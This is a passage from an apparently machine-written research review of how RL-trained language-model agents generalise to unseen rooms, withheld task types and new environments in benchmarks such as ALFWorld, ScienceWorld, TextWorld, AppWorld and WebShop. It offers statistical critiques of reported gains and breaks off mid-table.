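The test sets are too small to measure drops of this size. The 3.0-point drop comes from one failure in familiar rooms and five in new ones, so its standard error is about 1.8 points. If all 274 tasks were equally hard for the agent, at least five of its six failures would be in the new rooms about 10% of the time. The standard error is nearly 5 points for SFT and ETO, which fail more often.

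Results for single task types depend on even fewer failures. The agent's largest drop, 12.5 points on examining an object under a lamp, comes from about two failed tasks. Its improvement on two-object tasks, which Fei and colleagues highlight, comes from a single failed task in a familiar room.

Models with no training in ALFWorld show gaps too. Fei and colleagues tested five, whose scores changed by −6.3 to +4.1 points between the two sets. None had trained in the "seen" rooms, so these gaps presumably come from luck or differences in task difficulty.

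An agent can also perform poorly and still have a small gap, since one that fails every task has no gap. The SFT agent had a smaller gap than Embodied Planner-R1, although it failed about one task in five in both familiar and new rooms. When Song and colleagues trained an older model, Llama-2-7B, with SFT and with ETO, both agents did better in new rooms than in familiar ones.

The success rate in new rooms is much stronger evidence for Embodied Planner-R1 than the size of the drop. Embodied Planner-R1 completed 129 tasks there, compared with 106 for the SFT agent. That 17-percentage-point advantage is more than four times its standard error, although it comes from a single test of each agent.

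### What the unseen set changes

ALFWorld's simulator has 30 kitchens, 30 bedrooms, 30 bathrooms and 30 living rooms. Shridhar and colleagues define a task instance by the task type, the object, the object's destination and the room. The seen set repeats instances from training with the objects rearranged. The unseen set always uses new rooms, but the combination of object and destination may have appeared in training.

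The agent therefore has to search, because it can't rely on remembering that a certain kitchen keeps its mug in the third drawer. But the task types, the commands and the wording of the observations are all familiar, and mugs still tend to be in the same kinds of places as before. The opening text also lists every place the agent can go, and a single "go to" command takes it to any of them, so it doesn't have to explore to find out what furniture there is.

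ALFWorld's unseen set is a much easier test for agents that read text than for agents that see images. Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld for both kinds of agent, and intended the unseen set to measure out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning performance on data unlike the training data. In a new room, apples may have a different colour and cabinets a different texture, and the researchers report that purely vision-based agents often struggle with such changes. The text version removes these differences, because every apple is just "apple 1" or "apple 2".

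Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, argue that the official test sets of both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld stay close to the training data, because they hold out individual tasks but never a whole kind of task. In one experiment, they gave Qwen2.5-7B a few recordings of a scripted expert, which a search program picked from past episodes for their similarity to the current task. This raised the model's success rate in ALFWorld's new rooms from 29.9% to 83.6% with no change to its weights, slightly above the SFT and ETO agents in the comparison above. The new rooms are therefore close enough to past episodes that a model can complete most of the tasks after reading a few similar ones.

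### Ordinary fine-tuning in the same new rooms

Ferraz and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on demonstrations, using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. This agent completed 94.1% of the tasks in new rooms, while the rule-based expert that produced the demonstrations completes only 89.6%. The agent may have done better than the expert because the researchers trained it only on the expert's successful episodes.

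This result contradicts an argument that Fei and colleagues make for completion rewards. They found that their demonstration-trained agents scored around 80% in ALFWorld and suggested that relying on human-made data limits agents to about that level. With the same base model, the LoRA agent came within about three tasks of Embodied Planner-R1 on the 134 unseen tasks. The two studies used different prompts and training settings, so the comparison doesn't establish that the methods are equally good. But an agent can clearly get far beyond 80% in new rooms by imitation alone, so most of the 17-point advantage over SFT may reflect a weak baseline.

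Some baselines may be weak because researchers stop training them too early. Ferraz and colleagues noticed that their agents often kept getting better at completing tasks after the loss on held-out demonstrations started to rise, which is the usual signal to stop. They used ten passes through the data in their main ALFWorld experiments, while Song and colleagues used three.

Completion rewards are still more practical where demonstrations are expensive. Most tasks outside a simulator have no script that can generate demonstrations. In ALFWorld, a script can produce thousands of them, so a researcher who wants a high score in new rooms doesn't need reinforcement learning.

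### New task variations in ScienceWorld

ScienceWorld is less saturated, but its results are harder to interpret. Fei and colleagues call their figures completion rates, but the test scores probably include partial credit. They followed the test set-up of Song and colleagues, who used 194 seen and 241 unseen tasks and mainly reported the average graded score. No number of successes on 194 tasks gives the reported 83.66%, since 162 would give 83.5% and 163 would give 84.0%. Similarly, no number of successes on 241 tasks gives the reported 76.18%. If the test used these numbers of tasks, the agent trained on a 0-or-1 reward but received partial credit for unfinished tasks in the test, so it may have completed fewer than 76% of the unseen tasks.

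The unseen tasks are probably new variations of familiar tasks, as Song and colleagues describe them, rather than tasks in new rooms, because Fei and colleagues' prompt gives the agent a fixed list of ten rooms. A new variation might, for instance, involve a different substance.

The agent scored 7.5 points lower on these variations than on the seen set. All five models without training in ScienceWorld also scored lower on the unseen set, by 1.8 to 11.9 points, so its tasks are probably harder and the agent's drop is not necessarily a failure to generalise. Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained to become Embodied Planner-R1, had the largest drop of the five. Training raised its score by about 56 points on the seen set and 60 on the unseen set, so the improvement carried over fully to the new variations.

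ETO is the only method in the comparison whose score rose on the unseen set, but it is a doubtful point of comparison. ETO is meant to improve an SFT agent, and Song and colleagues found that it did so in ScienceWorld with all three models they tried. When Fei and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, its score on seen tasks was nearly 14 points below SFT's, which suggests that it was not working properly with this model.

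Fei and colleagues also trained an agent in ScienceWorld's normal mode, which lacks the easy mode's teleporting and already-open containers. The agent needed nearly 100 steps to reach an average reward of 0.6, compared with about 50 in the easy mode, and levelled off at about 0.82 instead of 0.88. A completion reward can therefore train an agent in the harder mode. However, these rewards were measured during training, and the experiment didn't test whether an agent trained in the easy mode could complete tasks in the normal one.

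### Training on easy tasks and testing on hard ones

Xi and colleagues did test transfer from easy tasks to harder ones, in five environments. They sorted the tasks by how well an untrained Qwen2.5-7B did over eight attempts, then trained one copy of the model on the easy tasks and another on the hard tasks, using GRPO with groups of eight. The table shows how each did on hard test tasks. The last column gives the gain from easy training as a share of the gain from hard training:

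| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |

In ALFWorld, training on easy tasks alone raised success on hard ones by 68 points. Both the training reward and the test score there count only finished tasks, so this result is clearer evidence about completion rewards than the 60-point gain in WebShop that Xi and colleagues emphasise. Because WebShop gives partial credit, some of that gain may come from purchases that met only part of the instruction.

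But "hard" here means only that the untrained model did badly. It may have failed many of these tasks because it didn't know the environment's commands, which an agent can learn from easy tasks. In ALFWorld the two groups also didn't differ much, since the untrained model completed 40.2% of the easy test tasks and 21.4% of the hard ones. SearchQA had the widest separation, with 79.6% on easy questions and 10.4% on hard ones, and training on easy questions recovered the smallest share of the gain there.

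Sorting tasks by a model's own scores can also exaggerate its later improvement. Some tasks end up in the hard group because the model was unlucky in its eight attempts, and it would do better on them next time without any training. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters avoids this problem because its own scores were not used to sort the tasks. Training on easy tasks raised its success rate on hard ALFWorld tasks from 8.0% to 82.0%, and training on hard tasks raised it to 92.9%, so bad luck explains little of the effect.

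In every environment, the 7B model did better on hard tasks after training on hard tasks than after training on easy ones. The 3B model did better on hard tasks after easy training in BabyAI and TextCraft. In TextCraft it reached 49.4% on hard tasks after easy training and 42.2% after hard training. A shortage of informative groups could explain this. Before training, the 3B model completed only 2.3% of hard TextCraft tasks, and at that rate at most 17% of groups of eight contain a success. The 7B model started at 16.0%, so up to 75% of its groups could contain one. But the test had only 43 hard tasks, so the 3B model's seven-point difference could also be due to chance.

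Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks first and hard tasks afterwards. In TextCraft, the 7B model trained this way scored 64.0% on hard tasks, compared with 57.3% when trained only on hard tasks. But this order gave the best overall score in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

### More rooms, more objects and longer quests

Wang and Ammanabrolu define difficulty by the structure of a task, which avoids the problem of sorting by outcomes. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one kind of TextWorld game at a time, using PPO, and tested it on 100 new games of other kinds. Their basic game has two rooms, three objects and a four-step quest. In the table, each column is a kind of test game and each row is a kind of training game, and the figures are success rates in per cent:

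| Training games | 2 rooms, 12 objects | 8 rooms, 3 objects | 8 rooms, 12 objects | 4 rooms, 6 objects, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 rooms, 3 objects | 40 | 51 | 27 | 12 |
| 2 rooms, 12 objects | 54 | 27 | 27 | 13 |
| 8 rooms, 3 objects | 50 | 68 | 51 | 21 |
| Same kind as the test | 54 | 68 | 51 | 59 |

Training on the basic game helped in every larger game. In games with more rooms or more objects, the agent gained about 70% as much as it could have by training on those games directly.

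Training with eight rooms transferred best. That agent did as well in games with both more rooms and more objects as an agent trained on such games, and in games with only more objects it nearly matched the agent trained on those. Training with twelve objects in two rooms was much less useful, giving 27% in games with eight rooms, compared with 51% from training on the basic game. An agent has little reason to learn to explore when there are only two rooms, however many objects they contain, which could explain the difference, although each figure comes from a single training run. Splitting the same amount of training between many-room and many-object games gave lower scores in all four columns than training on many-room games alone.

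The agents failed mainly on longer quests. No agent trained on four-step quests completed more than 21% of the eight-step games, while agents trained directly on eight-step quests completed 59%. A larger model with 7 billion parameters completed 28% without any training on quests, so using a larger model helped more than training the small one on shorter quests.

Part of this failure arises because longer quests give the agent more chances to make a mistake. If an eight-step quest is like two four-step quests in a row, an agent that completes 35% of the short ones will complete about 12% of the long ones. The agent trained on the basic game scored 12% on long quests, and between 27% and 51% on short quests in enlarged games, so it may have no special difficulty with long plans.

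In the ALFWorld experiments of Xi and colleagues, training on easy tasks gave 93% of the possible gain on hard tasks, while agents in TextWorld made at most about a third of the possible gain on long quests. Both studies describe their results as generalisation to harder tasks. But every quest in the longer TextWorld test required more steps than any quest in training, whereas ALFWorld's easy and hard groups could contain similar tasks.

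Wang and Ammanabrolu found some transfer in programming as well. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-Gym problems with at most 17 tests. On problems with 18 to 53 tests, the share of tests it passed rose from 2.8% to 7.6%, about the same as after training directly on such problems. On problems with more than 53 tests, it gained 3.6 points, compared with 8.8 from direct training. The evaluation set had only 25 problems, so these differences are weak evidence.

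### Demonstrations before trial and error

The TextWorld study also compared how well demonstrations and trial and error prepare an agent for longer quests. Wang and Ammanabrolu gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model different numbers of demonstrations from the basic game, followed by different amounts of PPO. They assumed that one demonstration costs as much as ten practice games and kept the total cost fixed, except in the first row, which has five times the budget. The figures are again success rates in per cent:

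| Demonstrations | Practice games | Short quests, before → after PPO | Long quests, before → after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 17 → 88 | 1 → 12 |
| 20 | 800 | 59 → 62 | 15 → 15 |
| 40 | 600 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 44 |
| 60 | 400 | 71 → 85 | 53 → 59 |
| 80 | 200 | 94 → 95 | 29 → 35 |
| 100 | 0 | 95 (no PPO) | 55 (no PPO) |

Wang and Ammanabrolu's figures don't support their conclusion that reinforcement learning is essential for generalisation. Training on 100 demonstrations of short quests, without any reinforcement learning, led to a score of 55% on long quests, while training on 5,000 practice games without demonstrations led to 12%. The mixture they conclude is best, 60 demonstrations with 400 practice games, reached 59%, only four points more than the 100 demonstrations alone. Adding PPO to the demonstrations changed the score on long quests by between −7 and +6 points, about what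 one would expect from chance.

The results are also erratic. The model trained with 80 demonstrations did much worse on long quests than those trained with 40, 60 or 100, and variation between training runs is the only obvious explanation. The ranking of the mixtures is therefore unreliable. There is stronger evidence that adding demonstrations works better than PPO alone, since every model with at least 40 demonstrations scored 29% or more on long quests before any practice.

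How the games present their quests may explain this advantage. In Wang and Ammanabrolu's example, the opening text lists the quest's steps in order: take the keycard, unlock the chest, open it, take the calendar. An agent that follows such a list item by item can handle eight items in much the same way as four. Every demonstration shows this behaviour, whereas a completion reward reinforces any routine that wins often enough, including one that works only in small games with short quests.

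## Tests on kinds of task left out of training

Some researchers leave whole task types out of training and then test the agent on them, to find out whether, for example, an agent that learned to wash a mug can also cool one. Tests in new rooms can't show this, because they use only kinds of task the agent has already practised.

### Three levels of novelty

Zhang and colleagues tested RLVMR, their method of rewarding tagged steps, at three levels. Cheng and colleagues used the same protocol for DERL, which searches for a reward formula. In ALFWorld, the researchers train an agent on all six task types and test it on the standard "seen" set (level 0) and the "unseen" set (level 1). For level 2, they train a separate agent on four of the types and test it on unseen tasks of the other two. The ScienceWorld levels follow the same pattern.

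The table gives ALFWorld success rates in per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over four seeds. Cheng and colleagues trained the GRPO and DERL agents themselves and copied the GiGPO and RLVMR results from Zhang and colleagues. In the second row, the reward is the plain average of the four scores that DERL combines, one for completion and three for step quality. DERL-base keeps one formula throughout training, while DERL-full switches to a new one each round.

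| Method | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, completion reward | 76.6 | 71.1 | 29.7 |
| GRPO, average of four scores | 88.1 | 85.4 | 30.5 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 83.2 | 48.0 |
| RLVMR | 89.1 | 87.9 | 56.3 |
| DERL-base | 91.0 | 89.1 | 65.0 |
| DERL-full | 91.8 | 88.3 | 76.4 |

In ALFWorld, the plain average beat the completion reward by 11.5 points at level 0 and 14.3 at level 1, but by only 0.8 on the withheld types. That last difference is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, which was two to three points. There was plenty of room for improvement, since DERL-full reached 76.4% on the same tasks. So the step scores helped the agent with the kinds of task it practised but barely helped on the others.

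The ScienceWorld results are less clear:

| Method | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, completion reward | 21.1 | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| GRPO, average of four scores | 37.9 | 31.3 | 18.0 |
| GiGPO | 25.8 | 15.2 | 4.7 |
| RLVMR | 46.9 | 34.4 | 26.5 |
| DERL-base | 47.7 | 43.0 | 30.1 |
| DERL-full | 98.2 | 95.3 | 31.3 |

The plain average rose by about 17 points on familiar task types and 7 on those left out of training. The 7-point gain could be due to chance, because the standard deviation across the four seeds was 5.5 points.

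### Why the plain average may not transfer

With equal weights, completion makes up only a quarter of the total reward. If the step scores run from 0 to 1, a rollout that fails with perfect step scores gets 0.75, while one that succeeds with step scores of zero gets 0.25. An agent trained this way may learn steps that score well on the four practised task types, even if those steps would not help it finish a different kind of task.

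DERL-base uses the same four scores and the same starting model as the plain-average agent, but combines the scores with a different formula. It reached 65.0% on the withheld types, although it trained for 100 epochs and the plain-average agent for 150. An agent trained on these step scores can therefore transfer well, and the way the trainer combines them seems to matter a great deal.

However, the search ranked formulas only on held-back tasks of the four training types, and those scores hardly separated the working formulas. In one search, every formula in the fourth round scored between 82% and 90%. The search proposed one of these formulas three times in that round, and the three agents trained with it scored 87.5%, 89.3% and 87.9%. The search was therefore good at discarding broken formulas, such as those that penalise success, but it chose among the rest partly by luck. Most working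 formulas might transfer well, or Cheng and colleagues might have picked an unusually good one. Testing several of them on the withheld types would show which is true.

Another formula from that search gave the step scores a total weight of only about 0.0001, and its agent still scored 86.5% on the held-back tasks. This reward is almost identical to a completion reward, but GRPO magnifies the small difference. When all the rollouts in a group fail, their rewards differ only by tiny amounts, and dividing by the standard deviation turns those amounts into advantages of the usual size. The step scores therefore determine the update when every rollout has the same outcome, a case in which a completion reward alone would give no signal. They have almost no influence when outcomes differ, so completion still takes priority.

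The two versions of DERL show that success on familiar task types can be a poor predictor of success on withheld types. In ScienceWorld, switching formulas during training raised success at level 1 from 43.0% to 95.3%, but raised success on withheld types only from 30.1% to 31.3%. In ALFWorld, the same change made no clear difference at level 1 but raised success on withheld types from 65.0% to 76.4%.

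### Are the withheld types simply harder?

The agent trained on completion rewards in ALFWorld scored 41 points lower at level 2 than at level 1. The two levels use different tasks, so this drop reflects both how new the tasks are and how hard they are. Comparing methods at level 2 is safer because they all face the same tasks. But Cheng and colleagues don't say which two task types they withheld, or how often the model could complete them before training. Its score of 29.7% after training would show almost no transfer if it could already complete 25% of these tasks, but a good deal if it could complete only 5%.

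Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, do report scores before training. They trained Qwen3-4B on four ALFWorld types, with a reward only for success, and withheld cooling tasks and tasks that involve placing two objects:

| Task type | In training? | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Yes | 91.9 | 95.5 | +3.6 |
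| Examine under a lamp | Yes | 52.9 | 83.0 | +30.1 |
| Clean and place | Yes | 48.4 | 67.9 | +19.5 |
| Heat and place | Yes | 44.8 | 86.6 | +41.8 |
| Cool and place | No | 42.8 | 58.1 | +15.3 |
| Pick two and place | No | 21.2 | 36.0 | +14.8 |

Training on the other four types raised success on both withheld types by about 15 points, so some of what the model learned generalised. Success on the two-object type was still only 36.0% after training, but it had started at 21.2%.

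The best comparison is between heating, which was in the training set, and cooling, which was left out. The tasks have the same structure, except that one uses a microwave and the other a fridge, and the model started within two points of the same score on both. Training raised success by 42 points on heating and by 15 on cooling, so roughly a third of the benefit transferred. The smaller gain on cooling can't be due to starting difficulty. The agent also didn't have to guess the command for cooling, because the prompt lists the available actions at each turn. It may have learned a habit from the heating tasks, such as carrying food to the microwave, that got in the way. However, these figures appear to come from one training run, and task types can differ in how much practice helps. Cleaning, for example, gained only 19.5 points even though it was in the training set.

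Other studies suggest that these two types of task are hard for most agents. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, prompted in the ReAct style and not trained in ALFWorld. The model completed 38% of cooling tasks and 41% of two-object tasks, compared with about 70% of tasks from the other four types combined.

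Cooling and two-object tasks seem to stay hard even for agents that have trained on them. *AgentOPSD* (2026) gives scores by type for two GRPO agents that apparently trained on all six types. Both completed 65.0% of cooling tasks, while one completed 47.4% of two-object tasks and the other 57.9%. On these two types together, each agent scored about 19 points below its overall average. If Zhang and colleagues withheld the same two types, nearly half of the 41-point drop would have occurred even if their agent had trained on them.

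Some tests deliberately combine novelty and difficulty. Ferraz and colleagues divide the task groups of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld into easy ones for training and hard ones for testing. This test is demanding, and realistic for anyone who can collect data only on easy tasks, but a low score doesn't show whether training on the hard tasks would have helped.

In ScienceWorld, a task type left out of training might be nearly impossible under the test's rules. *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) found that success on tasks about growing plants stayed near zero for every agent and model it tested, and attributed this to the step limit. Tasks like these could have kept DERL-full's score down to 31.3%, although a larger model has reached 46.1% at the same level.

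Jiang and colleagues also trained a second agent, LaMer, to use several attempts at the same task, writing a reflection after each failure. It scored 81.0% on cooling tasks and 50.2% on two-object tasks, well above the ordinary agent. The paper doesn't state how many attempts these scores allow. In WebShop, LaMer did worse than the ordinary agent on the first attempt (67.8% against 73.4%) and overtook it on the second. Its advantage on withheld task types may therefore come more from using retries better than from a better first attempt.

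### Warm-up, training length and model size

The methods in the DERL comparison also start training differently. RLVMR begins with a warm-up, a short stage of supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained their own agents directly from the base model. The warm-up teaches the format and basic commands before the agent receives any reward, and it could account for part of RLVMR's 27-point lead over the completion reward on withheld task types. DERL-base's lead over the completion reward is more convincing because the same researchers trained both agents from the same starting point, and DERL-base had fewer epochs in its final run.

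Model size makes a large difference. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RLVMR scored 56.3% on ALFWorld task types left out of training, and Zhang and colleagues report 83.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model on their hardest split.

*Gradient Coupling* (2025) uses the same three-level protocol and warm-up data, with 200 epochs of training. It adds an auxiliary classification task meant to make the model represent similar samples more distinctly. In ALFWorld, one of its 7-billion-parameter agents scored 92.8% at level 1 and 89.8% on the withheld task types. In ScienceWorld, the corresponding scores were 67.0% and 46.1%.

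So reinforcement learning in ALFWorld doesn't always lead to such steep drops. But these larger agents had a warm-up and extra training signals, so their scores don't show how well a 7-billion-parameter model would transfer after training on completion rewards alone.

### New applications in AppWorld

The best evidence for a larger model trained only on completion rewards comes from AppWorld. Its normal test set has 168 tasks in apps that appear in training. The harder "challenge" set has 417 tasks and includes apps that don't. A new app has different functions and kinds of data, so it is a bigger change from training than a new room, and arguably than a new household chore.

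Pu and colleagues tested their CANOPY agent on both sets. The figures are the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over four attempts:

| Agent | Turns allowed | Normal set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 32.4 | 19.7 |
| After training | 50 | 79.5 | 54.6 |
| After training | 100 | 83.2 | 66.1 |

With 100 turns, training added 50.8 points on the normal set and 46.4 on the challenge set, so the gain on the challenge set was about nine tenths as large. The trained agent scored 17 points lower on the challenge set than on the normal set, but the untrained model already scored 13 points lower there, so most of that gap is not a failure of the training to generalise.

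The transfer looks less complete when measured by the share of failures eliminated. Training eliminated 75% of the untrained model's failures on the normal set and 58% on the challenge set. Challenge tasks can also combine a new app with familiar ones, and the set is harder in other ways, so its score doesn't measure performance on new apps alone.

Doubling the number of turns added 11.5 points on the challenge set but only 3.7 on the normal set. Pu and colleagues found that the improvement was concentrated on the hardest tasks and on apps absent from training. An agent needs extra turns to find out what an unfamiliar app's functions do. The longer test also allowed more text and sampled the model's words less randomly, so the added turns may not account for all of the gain.

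The agent was also less consistent on the challenge set. AppWorld groups related tasks into scenarios of three. In a single run that Pu and colleagues submitted to the public leaderboard, the agent completed 67.6% of the challenge tasks but finished all three tasks in only 50.4% of scenarios. On the normal set, the figures were 86.9% and 80.4%.

LOOP, which Chen and colleagues developed in 2025, is an earlier example of an agent handling new apps after training on very few tasks. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 24 scenarios, and it completed 72.6% of normal tasks and 47.2% of challenge tasks on the leaderboard. This 25-point difference is almost the same as CANOPY's with 50 turns. However, LOOP's reward was the share of tests passed, so it is a precedent for transfer to new apps but not for training with completion rewards alone.

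### What stays the same when the apps change

AppWorld's new apps are easier to learn than their novelty suggests, because the agent still writes Python, runs it and reads the result. Qwen3-14B had seen a vast amount of Python before Pu and colleagues trained it, and a loop over a list of messages works like a loop over a list of songs. Every app also has documentation that the agent can look up during the task, so an agent that has learned to read it first doesn't have to know a new app's functions in advance.

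The habits that training reinforces are therefore useful with any app. For example, the LOOP agent became less likely to make up passwords, which helps with both payment and music apps.

ALFWorld also has constant features, such as its rooms and commands, but each task type requires its own sequence of steps and the environment provides no manual. That could explain why completion rewards transferred better in AppWorld than in the DERL experiment, where the agent ended at 29.7% on withheld types. But the AppWorld model was also more than nine times as large, and it trained with groups of 32 instead of 8. Retesting the CANOPY agent without the documentation for the new apps could separate these explanations. If its score on those apps fell close to that of the untrained model under the same conditions, most of what transferred was skill at reading and following instructions.

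## Tests in environments the agent never trained in

A move from ALFWorld to WebShop changes far more for an agent than a new app in AppWorld does. Two studies from early 2026 trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. Xi and colleagues found small average gains outside the training environment. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses almost everywhere. (This is a different group from the one that developed RSPO.)

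### One training environment and four others

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in WebShop, SearchQA, TextCraft, ALFWorld or BabyAI, using GRPO with eight rollouts per task. They tested each of the ten resulting agents in all five environments and averaged the scores over eight attempts at each task. The table gives the 7B scores, with those from the training environment in bold. The last two columns give the average change in the other four environments:

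| Training environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Change elsewhere, 7B | Change elsewhere, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – | – |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 | +6.3 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 | +4.7 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 | −0.7 |
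| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.1 | +4.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.2 | +1.4 |

In the training environment, scores rose by an average of 51 points for the 3B model and 41 for the 7B model. In environments the models hadn't trained in, the average gains were 3.3 and 3.4 points. The changes there varied widely, with 28 of the 40 scores rising and 12 falling. The earlier version of the paper called the transfer "weaker". The conference version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls it "unstable", which fits the table better.

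Over 60% of the 7B model's total gain outside the training environment came from tests in BabyAI. Without those tests, its average gain falls from 3.4 points to 1.7. The BabyAI gains may also partly reflect speed, because Xi and colleagues took their tasks from *AgentGym* (2024), which uses BabyAI's own reward as the score, and that reward falls with each turn taken. *How Does Scaffolding Affect Cross-Environment Generalization in LLM RL Fine-Tuning?* (Liu and Sjöqvist, 2026), a study of BabyAI transfer, gives the reward for finishing on turn t as 1 − 0.9t/T, with a limit T of 30 turns. By that formula, an agent that finishes in four turns instead of ten scores 0.88 instead of 0.70 without completing any more tasks.

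The largest gain was in WebShop, where the 7B model's score rose from 28.6 to 47.1 after training in SearchQA. Both environments require the agent to write search queries and pick out information from long results. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pastes the whole shopping instruction into the search bar, gets irrelevant products and chooses one from the wrong category. The agent trained in SearchQA searches for the key details and finds the right product. This is a single chosen example, but it suggests that searching for key details is a skill that could plausibly carry over.

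The benefit was weaker in the other direction. Training in WebShop raised the 7B model's SearchQA score by only 2 points. SearchQA scores are hard to raise, and even direct training added just 15 points, but the transfer was also weaker as a share of the gain from direct training. It was 14%, compared with 32% for transfer from SearchQA to WebShop.

Agents trained in other environments gained nothing on average in SearchQA and got slightly worse in ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict checks on actions and sparse feedback, such as ALFWorld's uniform "Nothing happens." But they classify TextCraft the same way as ALFWorld, with an all-or-nothing reward, strict checks, no list of valid actions, no need for world knowledge and unstructured observations. Agents trained elsewhere still gained 4 to 6 points on average there, so something else must explain the difference.

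### Did a list of valid actions cause the harm?

After training in BabyAI, the agent's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3, the worst result in the table. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to depend on it. WebShop provided no such list in their experiment, and the agent failed to produce valid actions there.

The 3B model's result is evidence against this explanation. It trained on the same BabyAI tasks with the same lists, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. A list may still have harmed the larger model, but training with one does not always lower an agent's WebShop score.

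Liu and Sjöqvist tested the explanation in a Stanford course project. They trained the 3B model in BabyAI twice, once with the list at every turn and once with only a few fixed examples of how to write actions. BabyAI scores rose from 0.273 to 0.321 with the list and to 0.323 without it. When the researchers removed the list at test time, the two agents scored 0.273 and 0.281, compared with 0.188 for the untrained model. The agent trained with the list therefore didn't depend on it much more than the other agent. Both agents scored 0.013 in ALFWorld, the same as the untrained model, and adding a BabyAI-style list to the ALFWorld prompts made no difference.

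These results are weak evidence about transfer. A score of 0.013 is one success in 80 games, so there was almost no room for the score to fall. The training also had much less effect than in the original study. It added 5 points in BabyAI, while Xi and colleagues' training added 25 to the same model. An agent that has learned so little may not have developed a dependence yet. The project also had only one main training run for each condition and did not test WebShop, where the large drop occurred.

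In experiments by Liu, Guan and colleagues, most scores fell in environments the agents had never trained in, even though the prompts listed the permitted actions in every environment, during both training and testing.

An agent may also learn a habit that suits its training environment but is wrong elsewhere. *Gym-V* (2026), a study of agents that see images, attributes its worst cases of harmful transfer in single-turn tasks to default strategies of this kind. Liu and Sjöqvist describe a similar failure. Their agent, trained in BabyAI and asked to heat an apple in ALFWorld, found no apple in the fridge and picked up a potato instead. It spent the rest of the episode trying to put the potato in the microwave or cool it with a "refrigerator 1" that did not exist. Acting on the nearest visible object works well in BabyAI, where most tasks involve one object and one action. But the untrained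 model also failed nearly every ALFWorld game, so this episode doesn't show that BabyAI training caused the mistake.

### How the agents failed

Xi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to sort failed rollouts into eight types, including misreading instructions, taking invalid actions, guessing, contradicting earlier steps and stopping too soon. They compared agents tested in their own training environment with agents trained elsewhere.

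In WebShop, inconsistent memory, such as forgetting a result or repeating a finished step, accounted for 4.3% of the failures of agents trained there and 21.9% of the failures of agents trained elsewhere. Agents trained elsewhere also failed much more often, so if one treats the 7B scores as success rates, inconsistent memory affected under 1% of attempts by the agent trained in WebShop and about 15% of attempts by the others. WebShop's long product pages may be the reason, because they give an agent much more to keep track of than a list of furniture does.

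In SearchQA, by contrast, guessing or making up facts accounted for 23.8% of failures among agents trained there and 21.2% among agents trained elsewhere. Xi and colleagues say that this weakness limits generalisation, but agents trained in SearchQA show it to a similar degree. This is unsurprising, because a completion reward also reinforces lucky guesses.

More than 10% of failures in every setting involved what Xi and colleagues call confirmation bias, in which an agent becomes sure, without checking, that it has the answer or has finished a step. They conclude that trained agents tend to be overconfident. To show that training caused this, they would need to compare these failures with those of the untrained models.

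An agent trained in a different environment may also be unable to recover when a search fails. In one SearchQA example, the agent trained in ALFWorld repeated almost the same query until it failed, while the agent trained in SearchQA made its queries more specific and found the answer.

### Losses in four environments

Liu, Guan and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B agents, each in one of four environments (ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban or ScienceWorld). They trained for 150 steps with groups of eight, repeated each run with three seeds, and averaged the success rate over each agent's last four checkpoints.

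The untrained Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so its scores there had no room to fall. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. V1 had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. V2 had supervised fine-tuning on expert rollouts from ScienceWorld and on rollouts that V1 had produced in ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the training environment in bold. A dagger marks environments in which the agent had never trained at any stage:

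| Starting model | Training environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | None | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| V1 | ALFWorld | **73.0** | 15.2 | 14.0 † | – |
| V1 | WebShop | 10.8 † | **58.0** | 12.8 † | – |
| V1 | Sokoban | 20.5 † | 15.0 | **48.5** | – |
| V2 | None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| V2 | ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 † | 10.0 |
| V2 | WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 † | 13.8 |
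| V2 | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
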